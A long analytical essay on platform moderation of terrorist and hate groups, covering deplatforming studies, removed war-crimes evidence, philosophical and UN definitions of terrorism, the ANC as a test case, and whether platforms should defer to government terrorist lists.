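In *Disrupting hate*, Meta researchers Thomas and Wahedi (2023) studied six occasions when Facebook removed several hundred core members of a banned hate organisation at once. They examined what happened to the removed members' audience, defined as users who had interacted with them in the previous month or seen more than four of their posts. They sampled a tenth of this audience, 26,359 people, and tracked them daily for 44 days.

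Facebook removed the organisations at different times, depending on when its investigators had gathered enough evidence. This let the researchers compare the audience of an organisation that had just been removed with the audiences of those not yet removed. All the audiences had been following similar trends beforehand, so the removal probably caused any gap that opened afterwards.

Users had been seeing an average of 4.9 pieces of hateful content a day, and the removals cut this by nearly half a piece, or about a tenth. Only part of the drop came from losing the removed members' own posts, because users also saw less hate from other people. Users also posted slightly less hateful content, but they posted less of everything, so the hateful share of their posts stayed the same. Those who had seen the most content from the removed members viewed and posted more hate at first, but this reversed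 within two months.

The staggered timing makes this stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. But Facebook's software classified which posts were hateful, outsiders cannot check the individual data, and the study covers only Facebook. Thomas and Wahedi argue that these users would have kept posting hate on Facebook if the organisations had still been reaching them elsewhere. That is plausible, though people can behave differently on different sites. The study did not measure violence, and it concerned hate groups, not armed movements that run hospitals and hold elections.

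Some people may leave a movement when its online community closes. In *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?*, Russo, Styzcen and colleagues (2025) studied Reddit's bans of large forums in the "manosphere", a group of fringe movements focused on men's issues. After the bans, more users joined a forum that helps people leave those movements. But after Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, shut down, its users moved to similar sites, and their total activity on such sites did not fall significantly (*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*).

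### Removing Islamic State's propaganda

In late 2014, somewhere between 46,000 and 90,000 Twitter accounts supported Islamic State. *Disrupting Daesh* describes what remained in early 2017, after two years of mass suspensions. The researchers tracked 722 accounts that supported Islamic State and 451 that supported other jihadist groups. About 65% of the Islamic State accounts were suspended within 70 days of their creation. The median account had 14 followers, compared with 177 in 2014.

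Supporters could still spread propaganda through Twitter. On April 3, 2017, the researchers found 153 accounts, nearly all of them pro-Islamic State, tweeting links to that day's releases. About two thirds of the accounts were gone by midnight the next day, but by then supporters were opening new ones for the next batch. The propaganda was hosted on dozens of other sites, and about 30% of the links the researchers had sampled since February still worked in mid-April. Sympathisers could no longer easily meet on Twitter, but a determined person could still find a video there.

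Fewer than 20% of the other jihadist accounts had been suspended by the same age. These included supporters of the Taliban and al-Shabaab, both of which the United States had also listed. A listing evidently did not determine how hard Twitter worked to enforce its rules, and Islamic State was the group politicians were complaining about.

Many of the supporters regrouped on Telegram, where Europol, the EU's police agency, led two campaigns against them. CREST's *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration*, a study from a British security research centre, analysed 7.8 million posts from 1,911 jihadist channels and groups. The October 2018 campaign had only a modest effect, and channels that opened afterwards lasted 302 days on average. After the November 2019 campaign, activity dropped sharply and stayed low. Supporters opened many more new channels, but these lasted 14 days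 on average because the pressure on them continued. National authorities also took action offline in 2019, so the decline can't be attributed to the removals alone.

Supporters then tried TamTam, Hoop Messenger and other small apps, and some went back to Twitter. *Mapping the Jihadist Information Ecosystem*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, found that jihadist material was still widely accessible on mainstream sites in 2019. This is consistent with the other studies, because material can be easy to find for anyone who looks for it even when far fewer people belong to a community that shares it.

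Tamar Mitts, a political scientist at Columbia University, has followed 114 militant and hate organisations across 67 platforms. In *Whack-a-Mole No More*, a review of Mitts's book, Olaizola Rosenblat (2025) explains that the groups look for a platform that will tolerate them and still has a large audience, rather than simply the one with the loosest rules. They keep milder material on the big sites. When several platforms tighten their rules together, the groups struggle to keep official accounts and rely more on unofficial ones. Olaizola Rosenblat mainly objects that Mitts measured a platform's strictness by counting the kinds of content its written rules prohibit. Enforcement can depart far from a written rule, as Twitter's uneven treatment of jihadists in 2017 shows.

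Caesmann, Grigoletto and Gschwent (2026), in *Censorship in Democracy*, tested whether the EU's 2022 ban on the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik led other people to repeat their message less. Pro-Russian posts fell by 21.7% among EU Twitter users who had been connected to the outlets, and other suppliers did not replace the lost content. This suggests that removing an organisation's own output can reduce what others say on its behalf, even without a ban on their speech. However, RT is not an armed group, and fewer pro-Russian tweets do not necessarily mean less violence.

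### Removing other people's praise

None of these studies shows what happens when a platform removes a patient's thanks for the Northern Front's clinic, or a tribute to "Shaheed Karim". The Oversight Board found no research tying "shaheed" to violence. Research on the wider subject is also thin. *Effectiveness of Educational Programmes to Prevent and Counter Online Violent Extremist Propaganda*, a research plan from April 2025, reports finding no systematic review of ways to counter such propaganda. Any judgement about a ban on praise therefore has to rest on evidence about related questions.

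The usual argument for a ban is that people who see violence honoured become likelier to support it or take part. Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd (2022), in *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*, reviewed 53 studies of how media relate to radicalisation. In the four experiments, exposure to material thought to radicalise people had a very small effect that could have been zero. The other studies found a stronger pattern. People who had seen radical content online were more likely to have been involved in political violence, with a correlation of 0.23 for those who had only viewed it and 0.28 for those who had engaged with it. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.)

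Those correlations are fairly large compared with other risk factors for violent behaviour, and they are the best support for a strict rule. But people already drawn to violence seek out radical content, and most of the studies could not establish which came first. Wolfowicz and colleagues rate the evidence as low in quality. The evidence is also limited to content that researchers classed as radical, which would include praise of a massacre but would be unlikely to include praise of a clinic.

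Hiding offensive posts doesn't necessarily change how people behave. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, each with 100,000 users. In the second, Nextdoor hid offensive posts from half the users, which cut their views of such posts by 95%. Those users visited, read and posted about as much as the others, and wrote just as many offensive posts. But rudeness between neighbours is very different from terrorism, and Nextdoor didn't tell people that their posts had been hidden. The paper cites an earlier Facebook study in which people who were told of a removal became less likely to post similar comments. A ban on praising a group could therefore teach people to stop praising it in public, even if they still think the same of it.

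The closest evidence on violence comes from a 2017 German law requiring platforms to remove hateful posts quickly. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) compared towns where many people followed the far-right party Alternative for Germany on Facebook with towns where few did. After the law, attacks on refugees fell further where the party had more followers, by 1% for each standard deviation (a measure of how much the party's following typically varied between towns). A separate comparison with 21 other countries suggested that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes a year.

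The estimated effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, and surveys found no improvement in attitudes towards refugees. The researchers conclude that the law worked partly by making attacks harder to coordinate. If so, removing posts that people use to organise would reduce violence most, and removing tributes to dead fighters would add little. However, a survey of ordinary social media users might miss a change among the very few who are disposed to attack someone.

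### Why an effect on attacks is hard to measure

The German researchers studied more than 10,000 incidents. Terrorist attacks are much rarer in most countries. Suppose a country has five a year, and a ban on praise would prevent one of them. Chance alone would typically move the yearly count up or down by about two, so researchers would need decades of figures to detect the drop. They could attribute it to the ban only if little else in the country changed during that time.

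Users also move between platforms, so a researcher who watches only Facebook may wrongly conclude that people who left it have changed their views. Companies often act at the same time as the police, as in the 2019 Telegram campaign, which makes it hard to separate the effects of removing speech from those of police action.

Outsiders mostly cannot see what platforms removed. Grüning and Katsaros note that companies release removal data only as totals. The German study could use only tweets that were still online, so part of the fall in hateful tweets was the removals themselves. Meta could learn more because it can see both the posts and who read them. It could run a trial like Nextdoor's, leaving up unclear but non-violent references to a listed group for some users, though the trial should not include recruitment videos. It would be too small to detect an effect on attacks, but it could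 show whether readers went on to look for the group's propaganda.

### Should platforms remove praise without proof?

Platforms have to set a rule even if nobody ever establishes whether removing this speech reduces violence. Some Oversight Board members preferred to err on the side of safety when considering the word "shaheed". Killings are irreversible, and Facebook is so large that even a tiny effect per post could lead to a few deaths without any study detecting it. Armed groups also put great effort into honouring their dead, presumably because they think it brings recruits.

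The reply is that the harms are certain and fall on people we can identify. Meta penalised both the Egyptian user who wrote "Ooh" and the administrator who posted an Indian newspaper's report about girls' schools. Neither had done anything to make an attack more likely, and restoring a post weeks later does not bring back the conversation it was part of.

The case for removing speech as a precaution is strong for a group's accounts, its recruitment material and open celebration of killing, because there is either some evidence that removal helps or little innocent speech to lose. The case is weak for ambiguous remarks, which are the least likely to cause violence and are also the most likely to be innocent. A cautious company also has to consider that removing posts can put people at risk, by hiding a warning or helping a murderer escape trial.

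### Videos that document war crimes

Armed groups often film their own crimes, and the videos that platforms have good reason to remove can also be useful evidence for investigators. In August 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, over the killing of 33 people. The warrant relied largely on seven videos from social media, some of them posted by al-Werfalli's own unit. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable*, published in 2020, counts at least ten cases in which European prosecutors used videos or photographs shared online to help secure convictions linked to war crimes in Iraq and Syria. In one, a Swedish court gave a life sentence to a Syrian who appeared in a film of rebels executing seven captured soldiers.

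Human Rights Watch checked the social media links in its reports and found that many no longer worked. It also published figures from the Syrian Archive and the Yemeni Archive, two projects of the nonprofit Mnemonic, which saves its own copies of social media content.

| Collection, as of spring or summer 2020 | Items | No longer online | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links in Human Rights Watch reports | 5,396 | 619 | 11% |
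| Syrian Archive, YouTube videos | 1,748,358 | 361,061 | 21% |
| Syrian Archive, tweets | 1,039,566 | 121,178 | 12% |
| Yemeni Archive, YouTube videos | 444,199 | 61,236 | 14% |
| Yemeni Archive, tweets | 192,998 | 15,860 | 8% |

These figures overstate what platforms removed from the collections, because they include posts that users deleted or made private, and the error messages rarely gave a reason. Some removals will have been for gore or spam. But Mnemonic had helped get 650,357 items restored after companies took them down, so the companies had certainly removed a lot. The collections also contain only what somebody found before it was removed. Nobody outside the companies can count the videos that software deleted before anyone watched them.

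National police can demand removed material with a warrant if they know it existed. The International Criminal Court has no such power over American companies and must ask a national authority to act for it. Journalists and human rights groups have no comparable way to get the material, and Twitter told Human Rights Watch that US law prevented it from giving them copies.

Human Rights Watch accepts that companies should promptly remove incitement. It wants an independent archive with restricted access, partly modelled on the American system in which companies take down child abuse images but preserve them for investigators. The archive would save much of the evidence while keeping it out of public view. In August 2021, as the Taliban took over Afghanistan, Human Rights Watch, Access Now, Amnesty International USA and Mnemonic asked platforms to preserve material from the country (*Human Rights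 Groups Call on Social Media Platforms to Preserve Evidence*).

An archive still depends on people who collect the material. After the United States sanctioned the three Palestinian organisations whose channels YouTube later deleted, rights groups including Amnesty International and the American Civil Liberties Union warned that the sanctions threatened the documentation of abuses in Gaza, according to JURIST's *Rights organizations condemn US sanctions on Palestinian human rights groups* (2025).

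### News from places that listed groups control

An archive for investigators doesn't help people who need information during a war, like the Syrians who wanted to know where the rebels were heading. In territory held by an armed group, the group's own media may have the only footage of an event. Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties, used material from pages linked to Islamic State to work out whom the American-led coalition's air strikes had killed. It had to save the material before platforms deleted it. Its founder told Human Rights Watch that the coalition once asked Airwars for a deleted Islamic State video because it showed civilian harm from a coalition strike.

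In April 2015 a channel linked to the Houthis posted a silent video of objects drifting down on parachutes over northern Yemen and exploding. Human Rights Watch found the village by matching the landscape to satellite images, and identified the weapons as American-made cluster bombs. Partly because of this evidence, the United States suspended new deliveries of the bombs to Saudi Arabia in June 2016. The video has since disappeared from YouTube. The United States now lists the Houthis as a foreign terrorist organization (FTO), so anyone who re-uploaded the video unchanged would probably break YouTube's rules.

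The Houthis and Islamic State had their own reasons to show dead civilians. Such footage can inform investigators, but it can also recruit fighters, and a platform that leaves it up accepts some of that risk.

### Does exclusion feed grievance?

Critics of removals often argue that banning people makes them angrier and more extreme. The main evidence comes from the American far right. Mitts (2021), in *Banned*, tracked almost 30,000 people who had accounts on both Twitter and Gab, a site with very little moderation. Those whom Twitter suspended later posted more hate speech on Gab than those it didn't suspend. A closer comparison, described on the political science website Good Authority, matched 762 suspended users with others who had posted in similar ways. It also found that the suspended users moved further towards extremism.

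Part of the increase may be displacement, because someone who has lost access to Twitter has more reason to post on Gab. The audience there is also much smaller. Mitts notes that Britain First, a British hate group, had 1.8 million Facebook followers before its ban in 2018 and could not attract as many on Gab and Telegram. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) found less sign of radicalisation on Gettr, another alternative to Twitter. Users banned from Twitter posted much the same kind of content there as users who still had Twitter accounts, though the banned users stayed longer.

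Some Islamic State supporters treated a Twitter suspension as a badge of honour. After the 2019 Telegram campaign, Amarasingam wrote in *Telegram Deplatforming ISIS Has Given Them Something to Fight For* that those who remain often "double down in their beliefs". The CREST study, which Amarasingam also worked on, found that the same campaign did lasting damage to the networks. Both findings can be true if a removal hardens a small core while the larger community around it breaks up.

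These studies followed extremists, but Meta's critics worry mostly about ordinary Palestinians, Kurds or Syrians who lose a harmless post. In Wang's interview *How Extremist Groups Navigate the Online Ecosystem* (2025), Mitts says that wrongful removals can cause a backlash. None of these studies shows that such users become more sympathetic to violence, though they plausibly feel wronged. Anyone who rejects the ban on praise because praise has no proven link to violence should be equally slow to claim that the ban causes violence.

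## Can "terrorist" be defined without taking sides?

Several philosophers and lawyers have defined terrorism without deciding whose cause is just. They define it as a method, usually violence against civilians that is meant to frighten other people into giving way, regardless of who uses it or why. People who accept such a definition can still disagree about whether a particular group is terrorist, because they may disagree about what it did, what it intended or who was a civilian.

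### The cause and the method

Whether a group's cause is just is a separate question from whether the group may use a particular method to pursue it. The saying "one man's terrorist is another man's freedom fighter" mixes up the two. Someone can think that a colony deserves independence and still think that nobody may bomb a café to win it. Rebels with a terrible cause might attack only soldiers, and an army defending its country against invasion might massacre villagers. The laws of war also separate the two questions, forbidding both the aggressor and the defender to attack civilians.

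If "freedom fighter" describes an aim and "terrorist" describes a method, one person can be both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Terrorism* (2007) explains why people seldom make this distinction in public debate. Insurgents tend to judge violence by its aim, so they call their own attacks liberation whatever the target. Governments tend to judge it by who commits it, so they call an insurgent attack terrorism even when the victims are soldiers. Each side now uses the word "terrorism" only for its enemies, but the Jacobins, who ruled France through mass executions in 1793 and 1794, applied it to their own policy without embarrassment.

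### Defining terrorism by the act

Igor Primoratz, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia's article, defines terrorism as deliberate violence against innocent people, or the threat of it, that aims to intimidate other people into doing what they otherwise would not do. For example, an attacker might bomb shoppers in a market to put pressure on a government. C.A.J. Coady, an Australian philosopher, similarly defines terrorism as severe violence aimed at noncombatants to produce political results through fear. Coady also includes attacks on property that people depend on for life and security, which could include a town's water supply.

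Neither definition mentions who the attacker is. *The Morality of Terrorism* (Primoratz, 1997) counts this as an advantage, because the same test then applies to states and their opponents, and to the left and the right. British and American bombers destroyed German cities in the Second World War partly to terrorise civilians into making their leaders surrender, and raids with that purpose were terrorism under both definitions. *Terrorism is almost always morally unjustified* (Primoratz, 2013) calls the state historically "the greatest terrorist". Rebels who kill a minister or a soldier are not terrorists under either definition, though they may be murderers.

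Attackers often deny that their victims are innocent. Émile Henry, an anarchist who bombed a Paris café in 1894, blamed everyone who was satisfied with the existing order. Osama bin Laden argued that Americans shared responsibility for their government's actions because they voted and paid taxes. Primoratz grants the attackers their grievance for the sake of argument, then asks whether the victims were responsible for it on any credible view of responsibility. A minister might be, but a café customer is not. This definition doesn't take sides between causes, but it does reject some theories of responsibility, and Primoratz concedes that some disagreement remains. That limitation seems acceptable, since bin Laden's theory would make almost any adult a legitimate target.

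Other philosophers prefer a wider definition. The one proposed by Per Bauhn covers any violence meant to intimidate people for political goals, whoever the victims are, so it includes the Russian revolutionaries who assassinated tsarist officials. Teichman (1989), in *How to Define Terrorism*, finds equally good reasons for a wide definition, which fits history and usage, and a narrow one, which is clearer. Some supporters of a wide definition object that a narrow one makes terrorism wrong by definition. Primoratz replies that it creates only a presumption that terrorism is wrong, which a good enough argument could overcome.

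Georg Meggle, a German philosopher, keeps the wide definition but separates terrorism that harms innocent people from terrorism that does not. He counts reckless and negligent harm as well as deliberate harm, so a bomb aimed at soldiers can fall into the first group if it kills passers-by.

### Defining terrorism by the actor

Many governments assume that only non-state groups can commit terrorism. On that view, a rebel group that bombs a city to frighten its residents commits terrorism, while a state that does the same commits an act of war, possibly a war crime.

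Defining terrorism in a way that exempts states has a reasonable legal defence. The laws of war and human rights law already forbid states to attack civilians, so a law on terrorism can concentrate on groups that those rules reach less easily. But "terrorism" carries a stigma that "unlawful attack" does not, so a definition that exempts one party to a conflict takes a side before anyone looks at what either party did. Some governments go further and call all insurgent violence terrorism, even when the rebels have fought only soldiers.

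Meta combines the two approaches. Its definition of a terrorist requires violence against civilians and covers only non-state actors, so it is fairly neutral between rebel groups but not between rebels and states.

### Could terrorism in this sense ever be right?

The American philosopher Virginia Held considers a hypothetical society that respects one group's rights but violates the same rights of another, where limited terrorism is the only way to reach a society that respects everyone's. Rights will be violated during the transition whatever anyone does. Held thinks it fairer for the privileged group to bear some of those violations than for the oppressed group to go on bearing them all.

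Primoratz objects that Held would sacrifice individuals to even out the burdens between groups. A child in the privileged group has her own right to life and has not violated anyone else's. Held answers that leaving the oppressed as they are also ignores individuals whose rights the society already violates. This is fair, but it doesn't explain why that child should suffer for those violations. Held's argument also requires that nothing else would work, which attackers can hardly ever know.

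Ted Honderich, a philosopher at University College London, judged terrorism by its consequences. In *After the Terror*, prompted by the September 11 attacks, he wrote that we must take rational steps to rescue people from wretched lives, and that allowing such lives to continue can be as wrong as killing. He condemned September 11, partly because the attackers had no good reason to expect it to rescue people from such lives, but claimed that Palestinians had a moral right to their terrorism against Israel. He defined terrorism as "violence, short of war, political, illegal and prima facie wrong", which does not require civilian victims, but his claim about Palestinians covered attacks on civilians.

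Critics of judging terrorism by its results object that this gives a victim's innocence no weight of its own, so it would also permit a court to punish an innocent person whenever that did enough good. Nicholas Fotion, who also judges terrorism largely by its results, sets three tests for justifying it: the aim must be good enough, terrorism must achieve it, and there must be no less harmful way to do so. Fotion thinks attacks on innocent people always fail the last test, because the attackers could fight the opposing army instead. A weak group might reply that fighting the army would be suicidal, but that does not explain why bystanders should bear the danger instead.

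Michael Walzer argues that a state, Britain, was justified in bombing German civilians while it faced a "supreme emergency", meaning an imminent threat of something morally unthinkable. In early 1942 Britain seemed likely to lose to Nazi Germany and had few other ways to strike back. By early 1943 it was clear that Germany would not win, and Walzer condemns the bombing that continued for two more years.

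Walzer later extended the exception to any political community whose survival and freedom are at stake. Primoratz thinks this goes much too far, since losing independence is not the same as being exterminated. He would allow terrorism only to stop the extermination or ethnic cleansing of a whole people, and only with very good grounds for thinking that it would succeed and that nothing else would. There may never have been such a case. Coady and Stephen Nathanson reject even this exception because people would abuse it. That is a strong argument for keeping the exception out of public rules, since almost every armed movement believes it faces an emergency, but it is less convincing when applied to a people who really are facing extermination.

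A neutral definition of terrorism is useful in arguments like the one between Walzer and his critics, who can agree that the bombing of German cities was terrorism and still disagree about whether it was justified.

### Why the United Nations has no agreed definition

The first international attempt to define terrorism followed the assassination of King Alexander of Yugoslavia in Marseille in 1934. According to *Defining terrorism*, Castillo's (2026) guide for the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the League of Nations adopted a treaty in 1937 that defined terrorism as "criminal acts directed against a State" and meant to create terror. Only British India ratified it. The treaty protected states but did not restrain them. Primoratz does not consider heads of state innocent in the relevant sense, so he would call the killing of Alexander an assassination, not terrorism.

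A UN committee set up in 1972 failed to agree on a definition of terrorism, and since 1996 states have been negotiating a draft convention proposed by India. The draft covers unlawful acts that intentionally cause death, serious injury or major damage to property in order to intimidate a population or coerce a government. States have mainly disagreed about whom to exempt. One version left the activities of "armed forces" in a conflict to the laws of war. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a bloc of 57 states, wanted the exemption to cover "the parties" to a conflict, including in situations of foreign occupation, which would have extended it to groups fighting Israel. Some of its members also wanted the convention to cover state terrorism, but Western governments would not accept a definition under which their own agencies could be guilty.

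Bombing a civilian bus would still have been unlawful under the wider exemption, because the laws of war forbid any party from deliberately attacking civilians. But a member of such a group who bombed one would have been a war criminal, like a soldier who did the same, and not a terrorist. The states were arguing mainly about the label "terrorist" and whether fighters who attack only soldiers deserve it.

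Both sides have reasons for their positions. Iran told the UN's legal committee in 2018, on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement, that nobody should equate terrorism with a people's struggle against colonial rule or foreign occupation, according to a United Nations summary record. Algeria reminded the Human Rights Council in March 2026 that others had once labelled its own liberation struggle terrorist, according to *When Fighting Terror Threatens Human Rights* (Fuhrer, 2026). But Algeria's independence fighters also planted bombs in cafés, and those bombings were terrorism even though the cause was just. India, which has suffered many attacks by militants who cite a political cause, does not accept such a cause as an excuse. Its ambassador said in 2026 that "A terrorist is a terrorist!", according to the Herald Globe's *India demands political will for CCIT adoption at UN*.

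Ben Saul, the UN's special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, thinks the obstacles to defining terrorism are more political than legal, because most definitions already share a core. The Security Council came close to a definition in 2004, when it told states to punish acts meant to kill, seriously injure or take hostages in order to terrorise the public or coerce a government. It added that no political or religious motive could justify such acts. In 2026, Saul proposed a model definition that also requires a political or ideological purpose. It leaves out religious motives, because Saul thinks including them stigmatises believers. It also excludes property damage, unless the damage is a means of killing or injuring people.

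Saul's exclusions are less neutral. According to Tlhacoane (2026), in *Human Rights Council*, one exempts any act "intended to establish or re-establish democracy" or to safeguard human rights. Saul presumably does not mean to excuse a massacre carried out for democracy, but read literally, the exclusion again makes the label "terrorist" depend on the cause. Castillo's own proposal has no such clause.

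The convention remains unfinished. In 2026 the General Assembly voted 140 to 3 for a resolution that, among many other things, urged states to conclude it (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts Text Affirming UN Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy*). In October the draft was still before the legal committee (United Nations, *Measures to eliminate international terrorism*).

### The African National Congress under three definitions

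The African National Congress (ANC) campaigned peacefully against white rule in South Africa for almost half a century before the government banned it in 1960. In December 1961 its new armed wing, which Nelson Mandela had helped found, began blowing up power lines and government offices, with orders to avoid killing anyone. The police arrested Mandela the next year, and he stayed in prison until 1990.

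The ANC's methods later became deadlier. On May 20, 1983, its fighters set off a car bomb outside the air force's headquarters on Church Street in Pretoria, during the afternoon rush hour. The bomb killed 19 people, including two of the attackers, and injured more than 200. The casualties included both air force staff and civilians. In the mid-1980s the ANC also laid landmines on rural roads near the border, killing farmers' relatives and black labourers.

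American officials called the ANC a terrorist organization during the Cold War. In 1986 President Reagan accused it of "calculated terror", citing mined roads and bombs in public places, according to Transcend's *US Government Considered Nelson Mandela a Terrorist Until 2008*. The ANC was never on the FTO list, which did not exist yet, but its members faced restrictions under immigration law. Even after Mandela won the Nobel Peace Prize and served as South Africa's president, the Secretary of State had to certify that he was not a terrorist before he could visit, according to Agence France Presse's *Mandela finally dropped from US terror watch list* (2008). Condoleezza Rice, then Secretary of State, called the situation "rather embarrassing", according to BuzzFeed News' *Nelson Mandela Was On A U.S. Terror Watch List Until 2008*.

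President George W. Bush signed *Public Law 110–257* (US Congress, 2008) on July 1, 2008, shortly before Mandela's 90th birthday. The law added the ANC to a list of groups, among them Karen rebels from Burma, whose past acts would no longer count against them under immigration law. Congress did not decide that the ANC's attacks had never been terrorism. In the debate, one member of Congress called the ANC's campaign "a war of liberation" (Congressional Record, 2008). Reagan had condemned the ANC's methods, while this speaker was defending its cause, so both could have been right.

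The table applies three definitions to the ANC's attacks and to a South African raid against the ANC. In December 1982, South African troops crossed into Maseru, the capital of Lesotho, and killed 42 people, including women, children and 12 citizens of Lesotho. The table uses the broad actor definition, which covers all political violence by non-state groups. The last column applies Meta's published wording, because Meta has never had to judge these events.

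| Event | Primoratz's act definition | Actor definition | Meta's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANC sabotage from 1961 | No, because the attackers aimed at property and tried to avoid casualties | Yes | No; it fits Tier 2, which includes attacks on infrastructure that are not linked to deaths |
| Church Street bomb, 1983 | Only if the attackers meant to harm civilians | Yes | Probably, because a planned attack killed civilians, but Tier 2 is also possible |
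| Landmines, mid-1980s | Probably, unless the intended victims counted as combatants | Yes | Probably |
| South African raid on Maseru, 1982 | Only if the troops meant to harm civilians | No | No, because a state carried it out |

The Church Street bombing is the hardest case. Aboobaker Ismail, who commanded the ANC unit responsible, later told South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission that the air force was the target and that he regretted the civilian deaths. If that is true, the bombing was not terrorism by Primoratz's definition, though Meggle would still call it terrorism if the attackers were reckless about passers-by. Anyone who thinks the attackers chose rush hour in order to kill civilians will call it terrorism by Primoratz's definition too.

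Meta's wording does not resolve this either. Its definition of a terrorist covers planned violence that "causes or attempts to cause" harm to civilians, which seems to include unintended harm. But it has a separate Tier 2 category for groups that do not "intentionally and explicitly target civilians". A group that bombs a barracks and unintentionally kills civilians at a bus stop could fit both descriptions.

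Meta's two tiers broadly follow Primoratz's distinction between attacking civilians and attacking soldiers, except where a US listing overrides it. US immigration law counts serious damage to property with explosives as terrorist activity, so the United States could have listed the ANC for its early sabotage if the FTO list had existed then. Under Meta's present rules, that listing would have moved the ANC from Tier 2 to Tier 1 even if it had harmed no civilians.

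Putting the ANC in Tier 1 would have restricted what Mandela's supporters could post. In February 1985 Mandela refused an offer of release that required him to renounce violence, and his daughter Zindzi read out his reply at a rally in Soweto. Supporters could have called for his release, because Meta permits discussion of a designated person's human rights, but posting his reply without a caption would have broken its rule against channelling.

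### What people would still dispute

If everyone defined terrorism by the act, nobody could call a group terrorist just for fighting a government, or excuse it just because its cause was good. Rigstad (2008), in *The Senses of Terrorism*, doubts that redefining the word can resolve disagreements that are really moral. Rigstad is right that a new definition wouldn't settle whether Held or Walzer has found a justification for terrorism. Miller and Feltes, in *The definition of terrorism*, still think a definition is worth having, because without one the word is little more than ideological name-calling.

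Even a neutral definition of "terrorist" would not settle disputes over facts. The Oromo Liberation Army, for example, denies massacring Amhara civilians in Ethiopia. Intent is even harder to establish, because investigators usually have to infer it from the time and place of an attack, any warning the attackers gave, and the group's past actions.

People would also disagree about who is a civilian. The ANC argued that white farmers near the border were part of the army's defence system because many had weapons and military radios. Under the laws of war, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Owning a radio would not be enough, but reporting guerrillas' movements to the army might be. The labourers who drove over the same mines were civilians under any definition.

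The Truth and Reconciliation Commission judged the ANC's cause separately from its methods. It found that apartheid was a crime against humanity and that the ANC had committed gross violations of human rights in attacks that killed civilians. But the commission was judging particular acts, and it had witnesses and years of hearings. A terrorist list names whole organisations. Definitions of a terrorist act do not specify how many such acts make an organisation terrorist, or whether the label should extend to members who had no part in them.

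Governments that agree on the facts about an organisation can still disagree about whether to list all of it or only part. The European Union lists only the military wing of Hezbollah, while the United States lists the whole organisation, including its members of parliament and its clinics. The United States assumes that money and prestige pass freely between the wings, whereas the EU's narrower listing lets governments talk to the politicians. For the ANC, the same choice would have decided whether the label covered only the people who planned the Church Street bombing or also Mandela, who had been in prison for more than 20 years when the bomb exploded.

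## Should platforms leave this judgement to governments?

Platforms have fairly good reasons to follow a government's terrorist list when they decide who may hold an account, but much weaker reasons when they decide what other people may say about a listed group. Meta defers to the US government on both decisions. When the United States lists a group as terrorist, Meta puts the group in Tier 1 without checking whether it meets Meta's own definition of a terrorist.

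### What governments can offer

Tech Against Terrorism, a partnership set up with UN backing to help small platforms deal with terrorist material, makes the boldest case for deferring to governments. Its *Who Designates Terrorism?* (2023) argues that decisions about what counts as terrorism are political and that "democratically accountable governments" should make them, never private companies.

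Governments know things that companies don't because they can intercept messages, question prisoners and keep analysts on one group for years. *Terrorist Definitions and Designations Lists* (Meserole and Byman, 2019), a paper written to advise technology companies, counts this access to classified information among the main advantages of government lists. Few platforms have anything comparable. YouTube had 50 million users and 65 employees when Google bought it. Facebook had more than 150 terrorism analysts by 2017 and still struggled.

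People harmed by secret evidence cannot answer it, and platforms cannot see it, so they have to take the government's conclusion on trust. Experience at the UN suggests that outside scrutiny matters. Since 2009 an independent ombudsperson has handled requests for removal from the UN's Islamic State and al-Qaeda list. By early 2023, according to Tech Against Terrorism, 65 of the 93 completed cases had ended in removal. That share doesn't measure how often the UN lists people wrongly, because people with a good case are more likely to apply and some had probably changed since they were listed. But a platform that copied the list before those removals was restricting speech about dozens of parties the UN later took off it.

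Governments can also be held accountable for their lists. Voters can remove the ministers who draw them up, and courts can sometimes overturn a listing, whereas a company's policy team answers to its management. But most of the people Meta's rules affect live outside the United States. A shopkeeper in Beirut can't vote out the US administration that keeps Hezbollah on its list, and American voters have little reason to care whether the listing makes it harder for Lebanese people to talk politics. Accountability, the main advantage Tech Against Terrorism claims for governments, therefore mostly disappears when a platform applies one country's list worldwide. This doesn't prove that Meta would judge better, since the shopkeeper can't vote out its management either.

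Companies can also give up such decisions without handing them to ministers. Kaye and Pielemeier (2020) don't want companies to make politically sensitive decisions, but they want users to be able to appeal to independent bodies. They point out that France's Constitutional Council struck down a hate speech law partly because it bypassed the courts. Ministers or officials decide terrorist listings, and judges review them lightly, often without hearing from the people whose posts will be affected, so a listing would not obviously meet Kaye and Pielemeier's standard.

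A published list also lets people look up a name before they post. Meta gives up most of this benefit by keeping its own list secret, including the names it took from public US lists. A list also doesn't settle what should happen to the people on it. Facebook and Twitter responded differently to the same US listing of the Taliban. EFF describes how, when the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, Facebook worked to keep the movement off its services while Twitter let it stay. Twitter later removed the Pashto and Dari accounts of the Taliban's spokesman but left the English one.

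A fixed list can also protect a company from pressure. If a government demands a ban on its opponents, the company can answer that they aren't on the list. A company that judges every group for itself has to defend each judgement to officials who may be able to shut down its service. This protection has limits. Facebook, for example, blocked the YPG's page inside Turkey.

### Who chooses the list?

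The worry about corporate power is the hardest to dismiss. In *Crossroads*, Fishman (2019), who then ran Facebook's work against terrorist and hate groups, observed that staff at technology companies were deciding how to define terrorists, often without precedent and with "tremendous reach". After leaving the company, he called this power "awesome and dangerous" in Brookings' *Dual use regulation* and asked for much better oversight of it. Some of these decisions have been casual. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, said that he "woke up one morning and decided" to take the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site, offline. According to Lawfare, Prince was uneasy about this and said the hard part was finding a policy that Cloudflare could apply openly and consistently.

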